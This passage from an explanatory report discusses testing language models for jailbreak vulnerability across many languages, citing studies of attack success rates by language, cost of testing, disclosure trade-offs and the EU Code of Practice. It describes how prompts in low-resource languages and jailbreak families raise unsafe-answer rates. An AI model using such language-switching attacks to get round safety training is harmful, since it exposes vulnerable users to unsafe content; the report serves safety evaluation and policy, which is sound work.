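After the repair, testers need new requests in all 20 languages, including the languages that passed before, because retraining can make a model less safe. Running the original and repaired models on 550 new requests, both as standard queries and with three families of jailbreak, would produce 88,000 answers and cost about $490. The new requests shouldn't be translations of an old English benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum warns that if the English version was in a model's training data, the translated test may be compromised too.

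Suppose the developer will accept an attack success rate in another language up to 3 percentage points higher than in English. If both measured rates are 4%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −2.3 to 2.3 points, so the language passes. If both are 30%, the interval runs from −5.4 to 5.4 points, so the true gap could be larger than 3 points. The developer also needs an absolute limit on the attack success rate in every language, because otherwise a repair could close the gap by making English less safe.

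An average across languages would be a poor basis for the decision. Yong and colleagues compared published safety scores for ten languages, where a higher score means fewer harmful answers. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2), but it scored only 62.6 in Bengali, its worst language, while PaLM 2's lowest score was 70.1.

If the model still fails in a language, the developer can delay the release, add a guard model or restrict the riskiest topics in that language. Blocking the language would prevent harmful answers but also shut out everyone with a harmless question.

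After release, the developer should offer reporting forms in every supported language and regularly rerun a small private test set. An English-only form would miss many of the people most likely to find the failures.

### Will stronger models close the gap anyway?

Some evidence suggests that they might. Kanepajs and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted significantly more harmful requests in languages with less text on the web, but found no significant relationship for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B. In Maple and colleagues' tests, attacks raised the unsafe rate by about 21 points on the three smaller models. The rate on the five larger ones barely changed, if the overall average counts all eight models equally. Those results are not broken down by language.

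Singhania and colleagues' results for two Llama 3.1 models are less encouraging. The table shows the percentage of five-turn conversations with at least one unsafe answer.

| Model | English | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 51.5 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.5 | 54.9 | 62.9 |

The gap between Japanese and English fell from 38 to 21 points, but mostly because the larger model was less safe in English. Atil and colleagues found the 70B model safer overall on single prompts, so the effect of size seems to depend on the test. Where newer models have improved, their developers may also have added multilingual safety training, so the gap may not have closed on its own. The only way to know whether stronger models close the gap is to test each new one, and the cheap screening is enough for that.

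### Should a developer publish its weakest languages?

Publishing results by language could direct attackers to the weakest one, but that would help them far less than a working jailbreak. They can also find the weakest language easily themselves. At Kanepajs and colleagues' price, trying one request in 75 languages would cost about 42 cents.

Researchers already withhold some material when they publish. Maple and colleagues publish success rates but let only authorised auditors and trusted researchers examine the attack prompts, templates and code. Kanepajs and colleagues released their code but not their translated prompts, because they feared that other models might be trained on the harmful text. The Frontier Model Forum notes that material can also leak through translators, translation services and annotation platforms.

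The developer could reasonably repair the weakness, retest the model and then publish the rate for every language. If the repair takes too long, the developer could announce that the model failed the limit for that language without saying which attack worked. Keeping the failure secret indefinitely would leave Bengali speakers, and schools or companies choosing a model for them, unable to judge the risk. Testing before release matters even more for an open model, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

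### What industry does now

The Frontier Model Forum's brief endorses much of this programme, including native-speaking attackers, private test sets, regular replacement of prompts, and judges validated separately in each language. But the brief is guidance on emerging practice and doesn't record what each company does. It also says that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a few high-resource ones. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, signed in February 2026, recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

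MLCommons offers a general safety benchmark in English, French and Chinese, with more than 24,000 prompts per language, but lists its jailbreak benchmark in English only. Maple and colleagues don't name a language in their paper's statement of scope.

MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) describes a separate project in Asia, in which regional partners have written and checked more than 7,000 prompts that combine text and images. One is about whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement gift, which can cause offence because in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase about attending a funeral. These prompts test knowledge of local customs and hazards, not resistance to jailbreaks. MLCommons therefore has work on jailbreaks and on other languages, but no published benchmark that clearly combines them.

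### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026. These are the duties closest to the test cycle:

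| Subject | Wording in the code |
|---|---|
| Testing (Measure 3.2) | "model evaluations in the modalities relevant to the systemic risk", which must be at least state of the art |
| Defences (Measure 5.1) | "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)" |
| Strength of tests (Appendix 3.2) | "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" |
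| Outside testers (Appendix 3.5) | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" |
| Repetition (Measure 7.6) | "an updated Model Report at least every six months" |

The last two have exceptions, such as for models similar to ones already judged safe. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. It also can't normally delay an outside evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

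The chapter never mentions natural languages. "Modalities" refers to forms such as text, images and audio, so a developer could test text in English only and still cover that modality. The duty to match misuse actors arguably requires more, because any of them can use a free translation service, but the code doesn't state this explicitly.

The chapter also covers only "systemic" risks, and a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market to count as one. The chapter names four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Developers must consider others, including risks to public mental health, but the chapter gives little direct protection to someone in Dhaka who asks about self-harm in Bengali.

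Before the Commission published the code, Kanepajs and colleagues proposed that developers of the same class of models report how well each model works in the EU's 24 official languages and how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks in all languages. They saw the consultations on the code as an opportunity to introduce these requirements. They advised starting with reporting instead of a pass mark, because there was no agreed way to measure multilingual safety. The final chapter contains neither requirement.

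Nobody can test every language, as Kanepajs and colleagues recognise, since there are about 7,000 and people can mix them in countless ways. A workable rule might require developers to name the languages they tested, even if English was the only one, publish the result for each and let an outside evaluator choose some of the languages.
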